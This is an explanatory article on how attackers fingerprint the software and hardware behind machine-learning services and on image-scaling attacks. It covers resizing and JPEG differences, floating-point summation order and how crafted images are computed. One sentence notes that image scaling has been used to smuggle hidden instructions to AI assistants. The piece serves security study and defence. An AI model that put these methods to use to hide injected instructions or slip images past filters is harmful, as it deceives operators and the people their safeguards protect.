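# How attackers identify the software behind a machine learning system, and what they gain from it

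## What an attacker wants to know about a deployed system

A deployed machine learning model almost always relies on other software. For example, a service that screens uploaded photographs needs software to open the file, shrink the picture, carry out the model's arithmetic and turn the result into an answer. Together, these steps form the system's pipeline. An operator can choose among several programs for each step, and programs meant for the same job often give slightly different results. An outsider who can send inputs and read answers can use those differences to work out which programs a system runs. Researchers call this fingerprinting, after the older network security practice of identifying a remote computer's operating system from peculiarities in its traffic.

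An attacker who knows what software a system runs can build an input that fools that particular pipeline, or look up published security holes in the software. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) also mentions a harmless use for this kind of knowledge. A customer who can identify the graphics card behind a service can check that the provider supplies the promised hardware.

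### One photograph, from upload to answer

Suppose someone uploads a 1024 by 1024 pixel JPEG photograph to a service that either allows or blocks images. JPEG is a compressed format, so a decoder has to rebuild the pixels first. The uploader cannot see whether the operator uses Pillow or OpenCV, two common image libraries, or a decoder that runs on the graphics card.

Colour conversion comes next, often inside the same library. Most JPEG files store brightness separately from colour, and many store the colour at half the resolution. Software has to enlarge the colour layers and convert everything to red, green and blue values. An attacker can't directly see which enlargement method or rounding rule the software uses.

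The system then has to fit the picture to the model. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023) note in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* that almost all image classifiers work on square images of a fixed size, which makes cropping and resizing nearly universal. A typical crop cuts an image of 256 by 256 pixels down to its central 224 by 224, so the model never receives the outer 23 per cent of the pixels. Resizing can discard far more. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, the crudest method, keeps one pixel from each block, so shrinking the uploaded photograph to 224 by 224 leaves about one pixel in twenty. Bilinear and bicubic interpolation compute weighted averages instead. An outsider does not know the target size, the interpolation method, or whether the crop comes before the resize.

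Normalisation turns pixel values between 0 and 255 into small numbers centred near zero, usually by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. An attacker cannot see the constants or the numerical precision. The model then does mostly matrix multiplication, using a backend such as Intel MKL or OpenBLAS on an ordinary processor, or Nvidia's cuBLAS on a graphics card. Finally, some code formats the answer. It may return a score for every class, round the scores, or compare one score with a threshold and return only "allowed" or "blocked".

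A language model also runs on layers that its users cannot see. Wimbauer and colleagues distinguish the hardware, the software that computes attention (the operation that relates the words of a text to one another), and, on top of these, a serving engine such as vLLM or SGLang, which groups requests from many users and reuses earlier computations.

### Adversarial inputs and levels of access

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make the system get it wrong. In the usual notation, an attacker looks for a change δ to an input *x*, with size below some limit ε, such that the classifier *f* gives *x* + δ a different label from *x*. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that this describes the classifier alone. A deployed system first applies a preprocessor *t*, so the attacker needs *f*(*t*(*x* + δ)) to differ from *f*(*t*(*x*)). If *t* crops the image, a change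 confined to the removed border has no effect. In their experiments, a single unknown preprocessor made existing attacks up to seven times less effective, chiefly because the attacks used queries on changes that the preprocessor erased. Image-scaling attacks instead exploit the resizing step itself and don't need the classifier to make a mistake.

How much an attacker can learn depends on what the system returns. With full knowledge, which the literature calls white-box access, the attacker can compute exactly how each change to the input changes the result. Sources differ on what full knowledge covers. Sitawarin and colleagues use "white-box" to mean perfect knowledge of the entire system. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by a US research non-profit, defines full access as complete knowledge of the model's architecture, parameters and set of classes.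 Somebody who has downloaded a public model meets the *ATLAS* definition but may still not know how a service that uses the model resizes its images.

With less access, an attacker may still receive scores or probabilities with each answer. Hard-label access gives only the decision. Hard-label attacks typically find an input near the boundary between two classes and move along the boundary towards the original image, which takes many queries. Chatbot users generally see only text. This resembles hard-label access, except that each reply contains a long series of decisions, one for every word or word fragment.

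Wimbauer and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, running the model on three combinations of serving engine, attention software and graphics card. The probability of "Yes" was 38, 50 and 56 per cent. An attacker who sees these probabilities can tell all three systems apart with this one question. The word the model produced differed on only one system, so an attacker who sees only the text would have to ask something else to distinguish the other two.

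### What counts as reconnaissance of a pipeline

Reconnaissance means gathering facts about a target before attacking it. Reconnaissance of a pipeline means, more narrowly, inferring the implementation around the model from input-output behaviour. A configuration *c* is a choice of decoder, resizer, backend, hardware and so on, and *F<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) is the system's answer to input *x* under that configuration, with the model held fixed. The attacker sees inputs and answers and wants to learn all or part of *c*. Configurations that give identical answers on all the inputs considered form an equivalence class, and the attacker needs other inputs or more detailed answers to tell them apart.

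Several better-known activities look similar. The closest is copying a model, in which an attacker sends many queries and trains a substitute on the answers. Sitawarin and colleagues apply techniques from this work to the preprocessor, where there is much less to discover. The image classifier in their experiments, a ResNet-18, has over ten million weights, whereas a resizing step has a few plausible sizes and interpolation methods, which an attacker can try one by one.

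Identifying which model a service uses is another separate task. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, send a chatbot as few as eight questions and identify its model from among 42 versions with over 95 per cent accuracy. They look for questions that different models answer differently, but that the same model answers alike whatever its hidden instructions, its sampling settings or the application built around it. Someone who wants to identify the pipeline instead needs inputs that the same model answers differently when its surroundings differ. An attacker can do one task after the other, and Wimbauer and colleagues assume an attacker who has already identified the model and recovered its hidden instructions.

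*Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to identify the encoder behind an image service, the ready-made network that turns a picture into a list of numbers for a smaller classifier to use. For each candidate encoder, the attacker takes ordinary pictures and constructs, from random noise, images that look nothing like them but that the encoder maps to almost the same numbers. If the service treats the constructed images as it treats the originals, it probably uses that encoder. The method found the right encoder in most of the services tested and never identified a wrong one, at an estimated cost of no more than $100 per candidate. It does not reveal which decoder and resizer feed the encoder.

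Side channels are physical or timing traces that a computation leaves on a machine, and an attacker needs access to that machine to observe them. Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018), in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, ran a spy program on the same computer as the victim's model. The program repeatedly removed selected library functions from the processor's cache, its fast shared memory, and timed how long they took to reload. A fast reload meant that the victim had just called the function. From the order of the calls, the researchers reconstructed the layers of two well-known networks, VGG19 and ResNet50, after watching each process a single input. The spy program is hard to notice because it sends no queries, but the attacker has to get it onto the machine, perhaps disguised as a browser extension. The attacker also has to know the victim's machine learning framework beforehand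 to choose which functions to watch, and the framework is part of what reconnaissance of a pipeline is meant to discover.

Finally, an attacker may be able to identify the software from public sources, without querying the system. These include job adverts that ask for experience with a particular serving engine, engineering blogs and configuration files in public code repositories. Such sources go out of date, and they describe what somebody intended to deploy, which may differ from what is running. They are still the easiest place to start, since the attacker doesn't need to test for any program they rule out.

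An error message that names the library is harder to classify. Suppose an attacker uploads a damaged file and the service replies with an unedited message from Pillow. Read literally, the definition covers this, because the attacker sent an input and learned about the implementation from the output, but the attacker didn't have to infer anything. Network security has a separate term, banner grabbing, for asking a service to identify itself. Pasquini and colleagues discuss the equivalent for chatbots, asking the model what it is, and consider it unreliable. For example, Google's gemma-7b-it identified itself as LaMBDA or ChatBox, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct named DeepMind. A library's error message is more reliable because fixed code produces it, though an operator can delete or forge it in minutes.

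A reasonable test is whether the evidence would remain if the operator rewrote every message but left the computation alone. The name "Pillow" in the reply would disappear, so it falls outside the narrow definition. The service might well still reject this damaged file. Decoders differ in how much damage they tolerate, so an attacker could compare which files the service accepts and rejects with the behaviour of known decoders. That comparison is reconnaissance of a pipeline in the full sense, though in practice an attacker will use both kinds of evidence.

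MITRE's ATLAS catalogue uses different categories. In its July 2026 release, "Reconnaissance" covers any gathering of information for planning an attack, active or passive. It includes searching technical publications and the victim's websites, as well as "Active Scanning", in which the attacker probes the victim's system directly. The examples of active scanning are scans for open network ports and public AI services, which are quite different from comparing the low digits of two answers. Sending carefully constructed examples to identify a model's family comes under "Discovery", which is mainly about what attackers learn once they are inside a system. "Discovery" also has an entry that mentions the software stack used to deploy models, but there the attacker finds the stack by searching private sources. Fingerprinting a pipeline uses the method in the model-family entry to identify the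 software in the stack entry. Since it fits neither entry exactly, a defender who works through the catalogue entry by entry could easily miss it.

### The two-stage threat model

A threat model is a description of what an attacker has, can do and wants. The one that suits this subject has an offline and an online stage, and Wimbauer and colleagues describe it most clearly.

Offline, the attacker lists candidate configurations and builds a working copy of each, called a reference system. The attacker runs many inputs through all the reference systems and keeps the inputs on which they disagree as probes. Each system's recorded answers to the probes are its fingerprint. This can take a lot of work. Wimbauer and colleagues considered four serving engines, six kinds of attention software and three graphics cards, which makes 72 combinations. Only 30 of them work, and the researchers set up all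 30. An attacker who cares only about image preprocessing has less work to do, because running the candidate resizers takes little computing power and doesn't require a copy of the target's model.

Online, the attacker sends probes *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>n</sub>* to the target and receives answers *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y<sub>n</sub>*. The simplest rule is to choose the candidate *c* whose answers *F<sub>c</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) differ from *y<sub>i</sub>* least often. If the system picks its words partly at random, as most chatbots do, one comparison per probe is not enough, so the attacker repeats each probe and feeds the results to a trained classifier.

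An attacker can do most of the work where the operator can't see it. In the attack by Fu and colleagues, the settings imply about a million queries to each candidate encoder while the attacker constructs the images. The target receives only the 50 finished images for that candidate, plus ten ordinary pictures that serve for all candidates. Once the attacker has settled on a configuration, they can also use the matching reference system to build and test a tailored input, which is an adversarial input made for that one pipeline.

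The model's main weakness is its reliance on a list of candidates. A rule that always picks the nearest match will give a wrong answer when the true configuration is missing from the list. Fu and colleagues guard against this by naming an encoder only if exactly one candidate scores more than 1.7 standard deviations above the average of all candidates. For some targets, no useful list exists. Wimbauer and colleagues regard their method as infeasible against the proprietary systems of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because an outsider cannot build a working copy of them. The method suits services assembled from public models and open-source software, which an attacker can also install.

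## Why two libraries give different answers to the same operation

Two libraries can give different answers to the same operation for two reasons. Their programmers may have chosen different formulas, such as different rules for which pixels to average when shrinking an image. Or the libraries may use the same formula but round at different points in the calculation. Only differences in formula would remain if both libraries ran on a computer with unlimited precision. These differences are also much easier for an attacker to use, because a different formula can turn a black pixel white, while different rounding often changes only the seventh or eighth digit of a score.

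### One row of pixels, shrunk five ways

Suppose a program has to shrink a row of eight grey pixels, numbered 0 to 7, to two pixels, so that each new pixel replaces a block of four old ones. The old pixels have the values 0, 0, 200, 0, 0, 0, 200, 0, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Four reasonable rules for computing the new pixels give four different results.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
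| Take pixels 0 and 4 | 0, 0 |
| Take pixels 2 and 6 | 200, 200 |
| Average the two middle pixels of each block | 100, 100 |
| Average all four pixels of each block | 50, 50 |

Taking pixels 0 and 4 and taking pixels 2 and 6 are both nearest-neighbour interpolation. They differ only in where the programmer places the pixel centres. One convention lines up the left edges of the new and old pixels, which gives pixels 0 and 4. Another lines up the centres. The centre of a four-pixel block falls on the border between its second and third pixels, so the program also needs a rule for ties. Rounding up gives pixels 2 and 6.

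Plain bilinear interpolation averages the two middle pixels here because it weights the closest old pixel on either side of the centre by distance, and both are equally close. The outer pixels have no effect. Averaging all four pixels is a simple form of anti-aliasing, which uses every source pixel.

Programs that use anti-aliasing can still give different results. Many stretch the bilinear filter instead of taking a flat average, so it reaches four pixels to either side of the centre and gives the closest ones the most weight. For this row, the stretched filter gives 50 and 57. The second value is higher because its filter just reaches the bright pixel 2, while the filter for the first value just misses the bright pixel 6.

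Real libraries disagree in the same way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, drew a 6-by-6-pixel test picture and shrank it to 3 by 3 with nearest-neighbour interpolation. Pillow produced an entirely black picture and OpenCV an entirely white one. With bicubic interpolation, the two libraries' shades ran in opposite directions. The researchers had designed the picture to exaggerate the effect and note that ordinary photographs show much less of it.

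### How far resizing libraries differ on photographs

Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) found in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* that Pillow widens its filter the more it shrinks a picture, while OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow kept a fixed width by default. They measured the consequences with the Fréchet Inception Distance, a score that researchers normally use to judge image generators. It passes two sets of pictures through a neural network and compares the statistics of their features, so two identical sets score 0.

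The researchers shrank photographs of faces from 1024 to 299 pixels across with Pillow's bicubic method, then compared the results with the same photographs shrunk by other methods. A higher score means a larger difference. Pillow's bilinear method scored 0.64, TensorFlow's 4.34, PyTorch's 4.36, and nearest-neighbour interpolation 7.43. Artificial faces from the generator StyleGAN2 scored 2.98 against the real ones when Pillow's bicubic method had shrunk both sets. By this measure, switching to PyTorch's resizer changed the images more than replacing the real faces with generated ones did.

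The scores also suggest that an attacker should be able to tell fairly easily whether a system uses anti-aliasing. Identifying the library is harder, since TensorFlow and PyTorch scored almost the same. A smooth result does not prove that the system runs Pillow, because operators can change the defaults, for example by turning on the anti-aliasing option in TensorFlow 2.

These differences also affect a classifier's decisions. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment software, tested a ResNet-50 trained on pictures resized with Pillow's bilinear method. The model labelled 76.6 per cent of pictures correctly when the test pictures were resized the same way, 75.3 per cent with OpenCV's method of the same name, and 72.2 per cent with Pillow's nearest-neighbour method. Accuracy fell even though nobody had chosen the pictures to cause errors. Image-scaling attacks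 cause errors deliberately by changing only the pixels that a crude resizer keeps.

### Choices inside a JPEG decoder

A JPEG file divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 values and describes each block as a mixture of cosine waves. The decoder adds the waves back together, an operation called the inverse discrete cosine transform. The widely used open-source library libjpeg offers three methods: an accurate one and a faster one that both use whole numbers, and one that uses floating-point numbers. All three follow the same formula, but their programmers chose how coarsely to round intermediate results. This step therefore falls between the two causes of disagreement. In the whole-number methods, at least, the rounding is part of the program and doesn't depend on the chip.

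Next, the decoder enlarges the colour layers. Suppose two neighbouring colour values in the file are 100 and 200, and each has to cover two pixels. Simple upsampling repeats each value, giving 100, 100, 200, 200. The alternative, which libjpeg calls "fancy" upsampling, mixes three parts of the nearer value with one part of the farther, giving 100, 125, 175, 200.

Finally, the decoder converts brightness and colour into red, green and blue. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (Li, Dakkak and colleagues, 2019) compares the constants used by Pillow's predecessor, PIL, with those used by OpenCV. To find the red value, PIL adds 1.402 times the colour difference to the brightness, and OpenCV adds 1.403 times. For a brightness of 100 and a colour difference of 36, PIL gets 150.472, which rounds to 150, and OpenCV gets 150.508, which rounds to 151. Most pixels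 come out the same. The JPEG standard doesn't require decoders to agree bit for bit.

Li and colleagues also found that knowing the framework isn't enough to tell which decoder settings are in use. TensorFlow defaulted to the fast whole-number transform on some systems and the accurate one on others. OpenCV orders the colour channels blue, green, red by default, while PyTorch and TensorFlow expect red first. A programmer who forgets to swap them gets wrong predictions and no error message.

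Accuracy is a poor guide to whether an attacker could tell two decoders apart. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a ResNet-50 scored 77.38 per cent with Pillow's decoder, 77.40 with OpenCV's and 77.41 with FFmpeg's. Only Nvidia's DALI, a loader that can decode on the graphics card, stood out, at 78.14 per cent. The main results in *SysNoise* fit this pattern. For a ResNet-50 trained with DALI, switching to any of the other three decoders lowered accuracy by about 0.98 percentage points. Changing the resizer lowered it by 0.75 points on average and 1.69 at worst, and combining all the mismatches in the benchmark, including lower numerical precision, lowered it by 3.95.

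In one experiment in the same paper, FFmpeg scores about 1.1 points below Pillow and OpenCV. However, the appendix gives the same figures, 75.310 and 75.368, for an unrelated machine-learning decoder, so a copying error seems likely.

In that experiment Pillow and OpenCV differed by 0.004 points, a net difference of two pictures in the 50,000 of the standard test set. Yet Li and colleagues could see differences between the two libraries' decoded pixels, especially very bright and very dark ones. An attacker who could somehow see the pixels would learn a good deal from these differences, but one who gets only labels for ordinary photographs would learn almost nothing.

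### Equivalence classes and what they reveal about versions

Two decoders belong to the same equivalence class if they give the attacker identical answers on every input considered. An attacker can learn at most which class a decoder belongs to, however cleverly they analyse the answers. Adding inputs can only split classes, and making the answers less detailed can only merge them.

Beneš, Hofer and Böhme (2022), in *Know Your Library*, worked out the classes for JPEG decoding. They tested the 13 releases of libjpeg from version 6b in 1998 to version 9e in 2022, and version 2.1.0 of libjpeg-turbo, a faster offshoot of 6b. They compressed 1,000 colour and 1,000 greyscale pictures with one version and decoded them with all 14. They counted two versions as different if a single pixel value differed in any picture.

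| Decoder setting | Groups of versions with identical results |
|---|---|
| Default, colour pictures | 6b and turbo; 7 to 9; 9a to 9e |
| Default, greyscale pictures | all 14 together |
| Simple upsampling, colour pictures | 6b, turbo and 7 to 9; 9a to 9e |
| Fast transform, colour pictures | 6b and turbo; 7 to 9; 9a; 9b to 9e |
| Floating-point transform, greyscale pictures | 6b, 7 and 8; turbo and 8a to 9a; 9b to 9e |

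With default settings, the 14 versions fall into three classes. The differences between classes vary in size. Version 6b decoded 990 of the 1,000 colour pictures differently from version 7, and some of the differences were large enough to see. Versions 9 and 9a decoded only 267 differently, and by tiny amounts, so an attacker who sent one picture to distinguish them would fail about three times out of four.

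An outsider can recognise a library version only if an update changed the results for an input they can send, and the change appears in an output they can see. In libjpeg, version 7 introduced a new way of enlarging colour layers and version 9a a more accurate colour conversion, and under default settings, the results change at exactly these two releases. Version 8a improved the floating-point transform, which has no effect unless the operator has selected that transform. No setting in the study distinguished 8a from 8b, 8c or 8d. Version 9e changed a default for writing JPEG files, which an outsider might detect if the service sends compressed pictures back, but not if it only reads them.

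Whether two libraries give different results depends on the input as much as on the update. Greyscale pictures do not distinguish them under the default settings. Although libjpeg 6b and libjpeg-turbo give identical results on ordinary files, they differ on an unusual kind of file that halves the colour resolution vertically but not horizontally, because the libjpeg-turbo programmers had optimised the code for that case.

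This limits an attacker who wants to know whether a service still has a published security hole. A typical repair makes the decoder reject a damaged file that used to crash it, but doesn't change the pixels of any valid picture. The attacker therefore can't use valid pictures to tell whether the operator has installed the repair. They may be able to narrow the version to a range, but must then look for other evidence.

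Beneš and colleagues also ran libjpeg-turbo on an AMD processor and an Apple M1, which use different instructions to speed up the work. The results were identical, so a fingerprint from this decoder would help identify the software but not the chip. The compressed files that OpenCV produced matched none of the 14 versions. The study covered only one of the 35 versions of libjpeg-turbo released by 2021, and the library's changelog now lists a beta of version 3.2. An attacker would need to test current releases before relying on the groups in the table.

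### Floating-point numbers and the order of addition

Whole-number arithmetic gives the same total whatever the order of the additions, provided the numbers fit the format. Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which don't have this property. A 32-bit floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. One bit stores the sign *s*, eight bits store an exponent *e*, and 23 bits store the digits *m* after the leading 1. For ordinary numbers the value is

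(−1)<sup>*s*</sup> × 2<sup>*e*−127</sup> × (1 + *m*/2<sup>23</sup>).

Only a limited number of values fit this pattern, and the gaps between them grow as the values get larger. The step from one representable number to the next is called a unit in the last place, or ULP. *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) gives two pairs of numbers that are each 1 ULP apart: 1 and 1.0000001, and 10,000,000 and 10,000,001. Counting in ULPs lets researchers compare rounding differences in large and small numbers on one scale.

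At 16,777,216, which is 2<sup>24</sup>, the gap grows to 2. The number 16,777,217 does not exist in this format. If a program adds 1 to 16,777,216, the exact answer lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard tie-breaking rule rounds it back down. Adding another 1 has the same effect. Hence

(16777216 + 1) + 1 = 16777216, but 16777216 + (1 + 1) = 16777218.

Neither calculation contains a mistake. Each addition is as accurate as the format allows, with a relative error of at most 2<sup>−24</sup>. As *CertiSum* (2026) explains, the size of the error depends on how far the exact sum lies from the nearest representable number. Adding the same numbers in a different order produces different intermediate sums and therefore different errors.

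### How the order becomes a trait of a library or chip

Matrix multiplication consists largely of such sums. Each entry of the result adds up *n* products,

*c<sub>ij</sub>* = *a<sub>i1</sub>b<sub>1j</sub>* + *a<sub>i2</sub>b<sub>2j</sub>* + … + *a<sub>in</sub>b<sub>nj</sub>*,

and in a neural network *n* can run into the thousands. The specification that most backends follow, BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms), leaves the order open. Möller and colleagues quote its wording, which accepts "any algorithm that produces results close enough to the usual algorithms" in textbooks.

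Programmers use this freedom to make the calculation fast. They cut the matrices into blocks that fit the processor's cache, multiply the blocks, and add the partial results. The block size determines which products are added together first. Suppose the four products for one entry are 16777216, 0, 1 and 1. A library that adds them one after another gets 16777216. A library that works in blocks of two first computes 16777216 + 0 and 1 + 1, and gets 16777218. Möller and colleagues report that OpenBLAS on an Intel Xeon Gold processor uses blocks of 1024 by 1024 numbers and an inner routine that handles 16 by 4 at a time. Another library, or the same library on a processor with a different cache, may use other sizes.

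The width of a processor's registers also affects the order in which a program adds numbers. Modern chips can apply one instruction to several numbers at once (SIMD). A 256-bit register holds eight 32-bit numbers and a 512-bit register holds sixteen. A program that keeps eight running totals groups the terms differently from one that keeps sixteen. On Nvidia graphics cards, part of the order is built into the hardware. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), software can chain together many operations of the card's matrix units, but it can't change the order of additions within a single operation.

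Convolution, the main operation in many image classifiers, slides a small filter over the picture and computes a sum of products at each position. A library can rearrange the data and compute these sums as a matrix multiplication. It can also use the Winograd method, which needs fewer multiplications, or a Fourier transform. With unlimited precision, these methods would give identical results. In practice, the last two convert the data into another form and back, and round at each stage.

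Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) measured these effects most thoroughly, in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*. They ran the same trained models on the same inputs on 75 platforms, 64 with ordinary processors and 11 with graphics cards, all running TensorFlow 2.5.0. They compared the models' final probabilities bit for bit and found up to 26 different results. In an example from their conference slides, a model recognised a shirt with a confidence of 0.98742348 on two Intel processors and 0.98742346 on an AMD one.

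Among the ordinary processors, the number of equivalence classes ranged from 3 to 16, depending on the model. To find the cause, the researchers took nine processor generations with two cores each and compared the classes with the instructions that each processor supports. The nine generations fell into five classes:

- Intel Sandy Bridge and Ivy Bridge
- Intel Haswell and Broadwell
- Intel Skylake and Cascade Lake
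- Intel Ice Lake
- AMD Rome and Milan

The divisions matched differences in SIMD support, although the AMD processors also differ from Intel's in other ways. A hardware difference, like a software difference, can be detected only if it changes the calculation. Cascade Lake has special instructions for neural networks that Skylake lacks, but the two gave identical results, presumably because TensorFlow wasn't using those instructions.

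The number of cores also affected the result. With four cores, Ice Lake gave the same result as Skylake and Cascade Lake. With 16, all the Intel generations from Haswell onwards gave the same result. The researchers attribute this to each core's share of the work becoming too small for the wide registers. An attacker who rents a reference system with the right processor but the wrong number of cores could therefore record the wrong fingerprint.

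These classes depended very little on the input. The researchers tested one layer with twelve combinations of inputs and weights, some from the real model and some random, and found the same classes every time. In JPEG decoding, by contrast, greyscale pictures hide every difference under the default settings. An attacker who can read all the digits of a score may not need a special picture.

Differences can shrink as well as grow as they pass through a model. More multiplications tended to produce larger deviations, but the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, often reduced them, and in one convolutional layer two classes merged again. In a comparison of 14 processor configurations, 32-bit numbers unexpectedly gave the most classes, with nine, compared with three for 16-bit numbers and four for 64-bit numbers. Coarse 16-bit rounding removes many small discrepancies,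 and 64-bit precision prevents many from arising. With 16-bit numbers, AMD Rome processors appeared in all three classes, depending on the number of cores, so an attacker could infer little about the make of the chip from its class.

A discrepancy in the eighth digit rarely changes a label. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) points out that it does so only when the model's two leading answers are nearly tied. In a second example from Schlögl and colleagues' slides, the Intel processors labeled an item a shirt with a confidence of 0.50000011, and the AMD processor labeled it a coat. Identifying backends from outputs relies on scores with many digits or on near-ties like this one. Discrepancies can build up more in language models, because even a short question involves a great many matrix operations. Wimbauer and colleagues trace the different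 probabilities for their World Cup question to the same property of floating-point addition.

### When one machine gives several answers

A fingerprint is most useful if the target gives the same answer each time, but some systems do not. One cause is parallel summation. A graphics card divides a long sum among thousands of threads. In the simplest design, each thread adds its number to a shared total as soon as it is ready, an operation known as atomic addition. The hardware ensures that no number is lost, but the order of the additions depends on which threads finish first. A program can avoid this variation by storing the partial sums and adding them in a fixed order.

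Ordinary processors can also give different results for the same sum. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) computed one sum ten times on a processor with several threads. They got five different results, from 2.3542548638889717 × 10<sup>−7</sup> to 2.3542548638889731 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. When they forced the threads to add in order, all ten runs gave the same result.

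Truly random order seems to be uncommon when a finished model answers requests. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found it only in certain routines that unpack compressed weights. Schlögl and colleagues ruled it out in their experiments, where ordinary processors always repeated their answers exactly. On their graphics cards, 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs because of how the software chooses convolution methods. Before the first calculation, it times each available method once and picks the fastest for each layer, so a brief delay elsewhere in the computer can change which method it picks. On one Nvidia P100 card, 33 runs followed six different sequences of methods and gave four different results, and runs with the same sequence always gave the same result.

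This complicates the study's other finding about graphics cards. No two of the 11 cards shared a result, so the output seemed to identify the card uniquely. But an attacker who records each card only once could easily miss a result that the card produces only occasionally. To collect every result, the attacker would have to restart the reference system many times.

Adding numbers in a fixed order makes results repeatable on one machine, but other machines may use a different order. *CertiSum* describes a stricter remedy, exact accumulation, which keeps every digit of the running total and rounds once at the end. The order then has no effect, because the exact sum is always the same and has only one correct rounding. Two chips using this method would produce identical sums, so an attacker could not use those sums to tell them apart.

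Random variation can carry information about the hardware. Shanmugavelu and colleagues repeated sums of a million numbers 10,000 times on three types of graphics card, using atomic addition for the last step. The average and spread of the deviations differed between types. An attacker who repeated a probe often enough might be able to use this difference, but the experiment measured the sums directly, and an outsider would see only their effect on a model's answers.

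However, other workloads on the same machine can disturb the pattern. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025), by many of the same researchers, showed that the order of additions alone can change a model's label for an unaltered input. The order varied considerably between types of graphics card when other programs were running or when several virtual machines shared the hardware. An idle reference system may therefore not reproduce a busy target's answers, even if the attacker has guessed every component correctly.

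## Image-scaling attacks and resizing that withstands them

In an image-scaling attack, the attacker alters only the pixels that the resizer keeps, so that a person sees one picture and the model receives another. Xiao, Li and colleagues demonstrated this in *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) with two pictures of sheep. The machine learning framework Caffe shrank each picture's longer side from 672 pixels to the 224 that the classifier expected. The classifier then labelled one a white wolf and the other a lynx.

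The classifier made no mistake, so training a model to resist adversarial inputs gives no protection. One altered image also works against every model whose pipeline shrinks pictures in the same way.

An attacker could use this to get a forbidden picture past an automatic filter, or to corrupt training data. A person checking the labels sees a sheep labelled "sheep", but the model is trained on a picture of a wolf with that label. The hidden picture can also contain text. In 2025, the security company Trail of Bits used image scaling to pass hidden instructions to AI assistants.

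### The attack as an optimisation problem

The 2017 images were a proof of concept. Two years later, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, turned the attack into a problem that a computer can solve. The attacker chooses a large source picture *S*, which people should see, and a small target picture *T*, which the model should receive. The task is to find the change Δ that solves

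minimise ‖Δ‖<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>, subject to ‖scale(*S* + Δ) − *T*‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε,

with every pixel of *S* + Δ between 0 and 255. The quantity to minimise is the sum of the squared pixel changes. The condition requires every pixel of the shrunken picture to lie within ε of the target. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues set ε to one per cent of the brightness range, about two and a half grey levels.

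A 1024 by 1024 picture has over a million pixels to choose, in each of three colours. The problem is still manageable because common resizing methods are linear. Each new pixel is a weighted sum of old pixels, and the weights depend on the method and the two sizes but never on what the picture shows. Apart from rounding, the whole operation is two matrix multiplications,

scale(*A*) = *L* · *A* · *R*,

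where *L* combines the rows of the picture *A* and *R* combines its columns. If the output is 224 by 224, the target sets 50,176 conditions per colour, and the attacker has about 21 adjustable pixels for each of them. Minimising a sum of squares under linear conditions is a convex problem, so a standard solver can't get stuck at a solution that only looks best locally. Xiao and colleagues also split the work into single columns and rows, which makes it much faster.

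The attacker can work out the weights from the library's source code or measure them. Xiao and colleagues gave the resizing function a black picture with a white diagonal and read the weights from the result. Rounding to whole grey levels made these measurements slightly inexact, but the attack still worked.

An attacker can change fewer pixels when the scaling algorithm ignores some of them. Suppose a system shrinks a picture fourfold in each direction, so that each new pixel replaces a block of 16. The block is an even grey of 200, and the attacker wants the new pixel to be 100. If the system uses nearest-neighbour interpolation, the attacker only has to darken one pixel in the block by 100. With plain bilinear interpolation and centred pixels, the attacker has to darken the four middle pixels by 100 each. If the system averages all 16 pixels, the attacker has to darken them by 100 on average.

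More generally, if the weights are *w<sub>i</sub>* and the new pixel has to move by *d*, the smallest sum of squared changes is *d*<sup>2</sup>/Σ*w<sub>i</sub>*<sup>2</sup>, ignoring the limits at black and white. That gives 10,000 for nearest-neighbour, 40,000 for bilinear and 160,000 for the full average. With the full average, the large picture has to change as much as the small one, so the attacker can no longer hide anything.

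### Which pixels count

Quiring, Klein and colleagues, in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the weakness in 2020 to two numbers. The scaling ratio β is the old size divided by the new one. The kernel width σ is the number of old pixels, in one direction, that the method consults for each new pixel. The share *r* of the picture's pixels that affect the result is at most

*r* ≤ (σ<sub>h</sub> σ<sub>v</sub>) / (β<sub>h</sub> β<sub>v</sub>),

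where h and v stand for horizontal and vertical. When a 1024-pixel square shrinks to 224, β is about 4.6. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, with a width of 1, uses about 5 per cent of the pixels. Bilinear interpolation, with a width of 2, uses 19 per cent, and bicubic, with a width of 4, at most 77 per cent. The bicubic figure overstates the protection, because pixels near the edge of the kernel get little weight and the attacker can concentrate on the rest.

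The operator chooses σ, usually by choosing a library, but the attacker influences β through the size of the picture they upload. Doubling both sides of the picture cuts the share to a quarter, so limiting upload size makes the attack harder. In 2017, Xiao and colleagues suggested a strict limit that accepts only pictures already at the model's input size, but they acknowledged that a public website usually can't insist on this.

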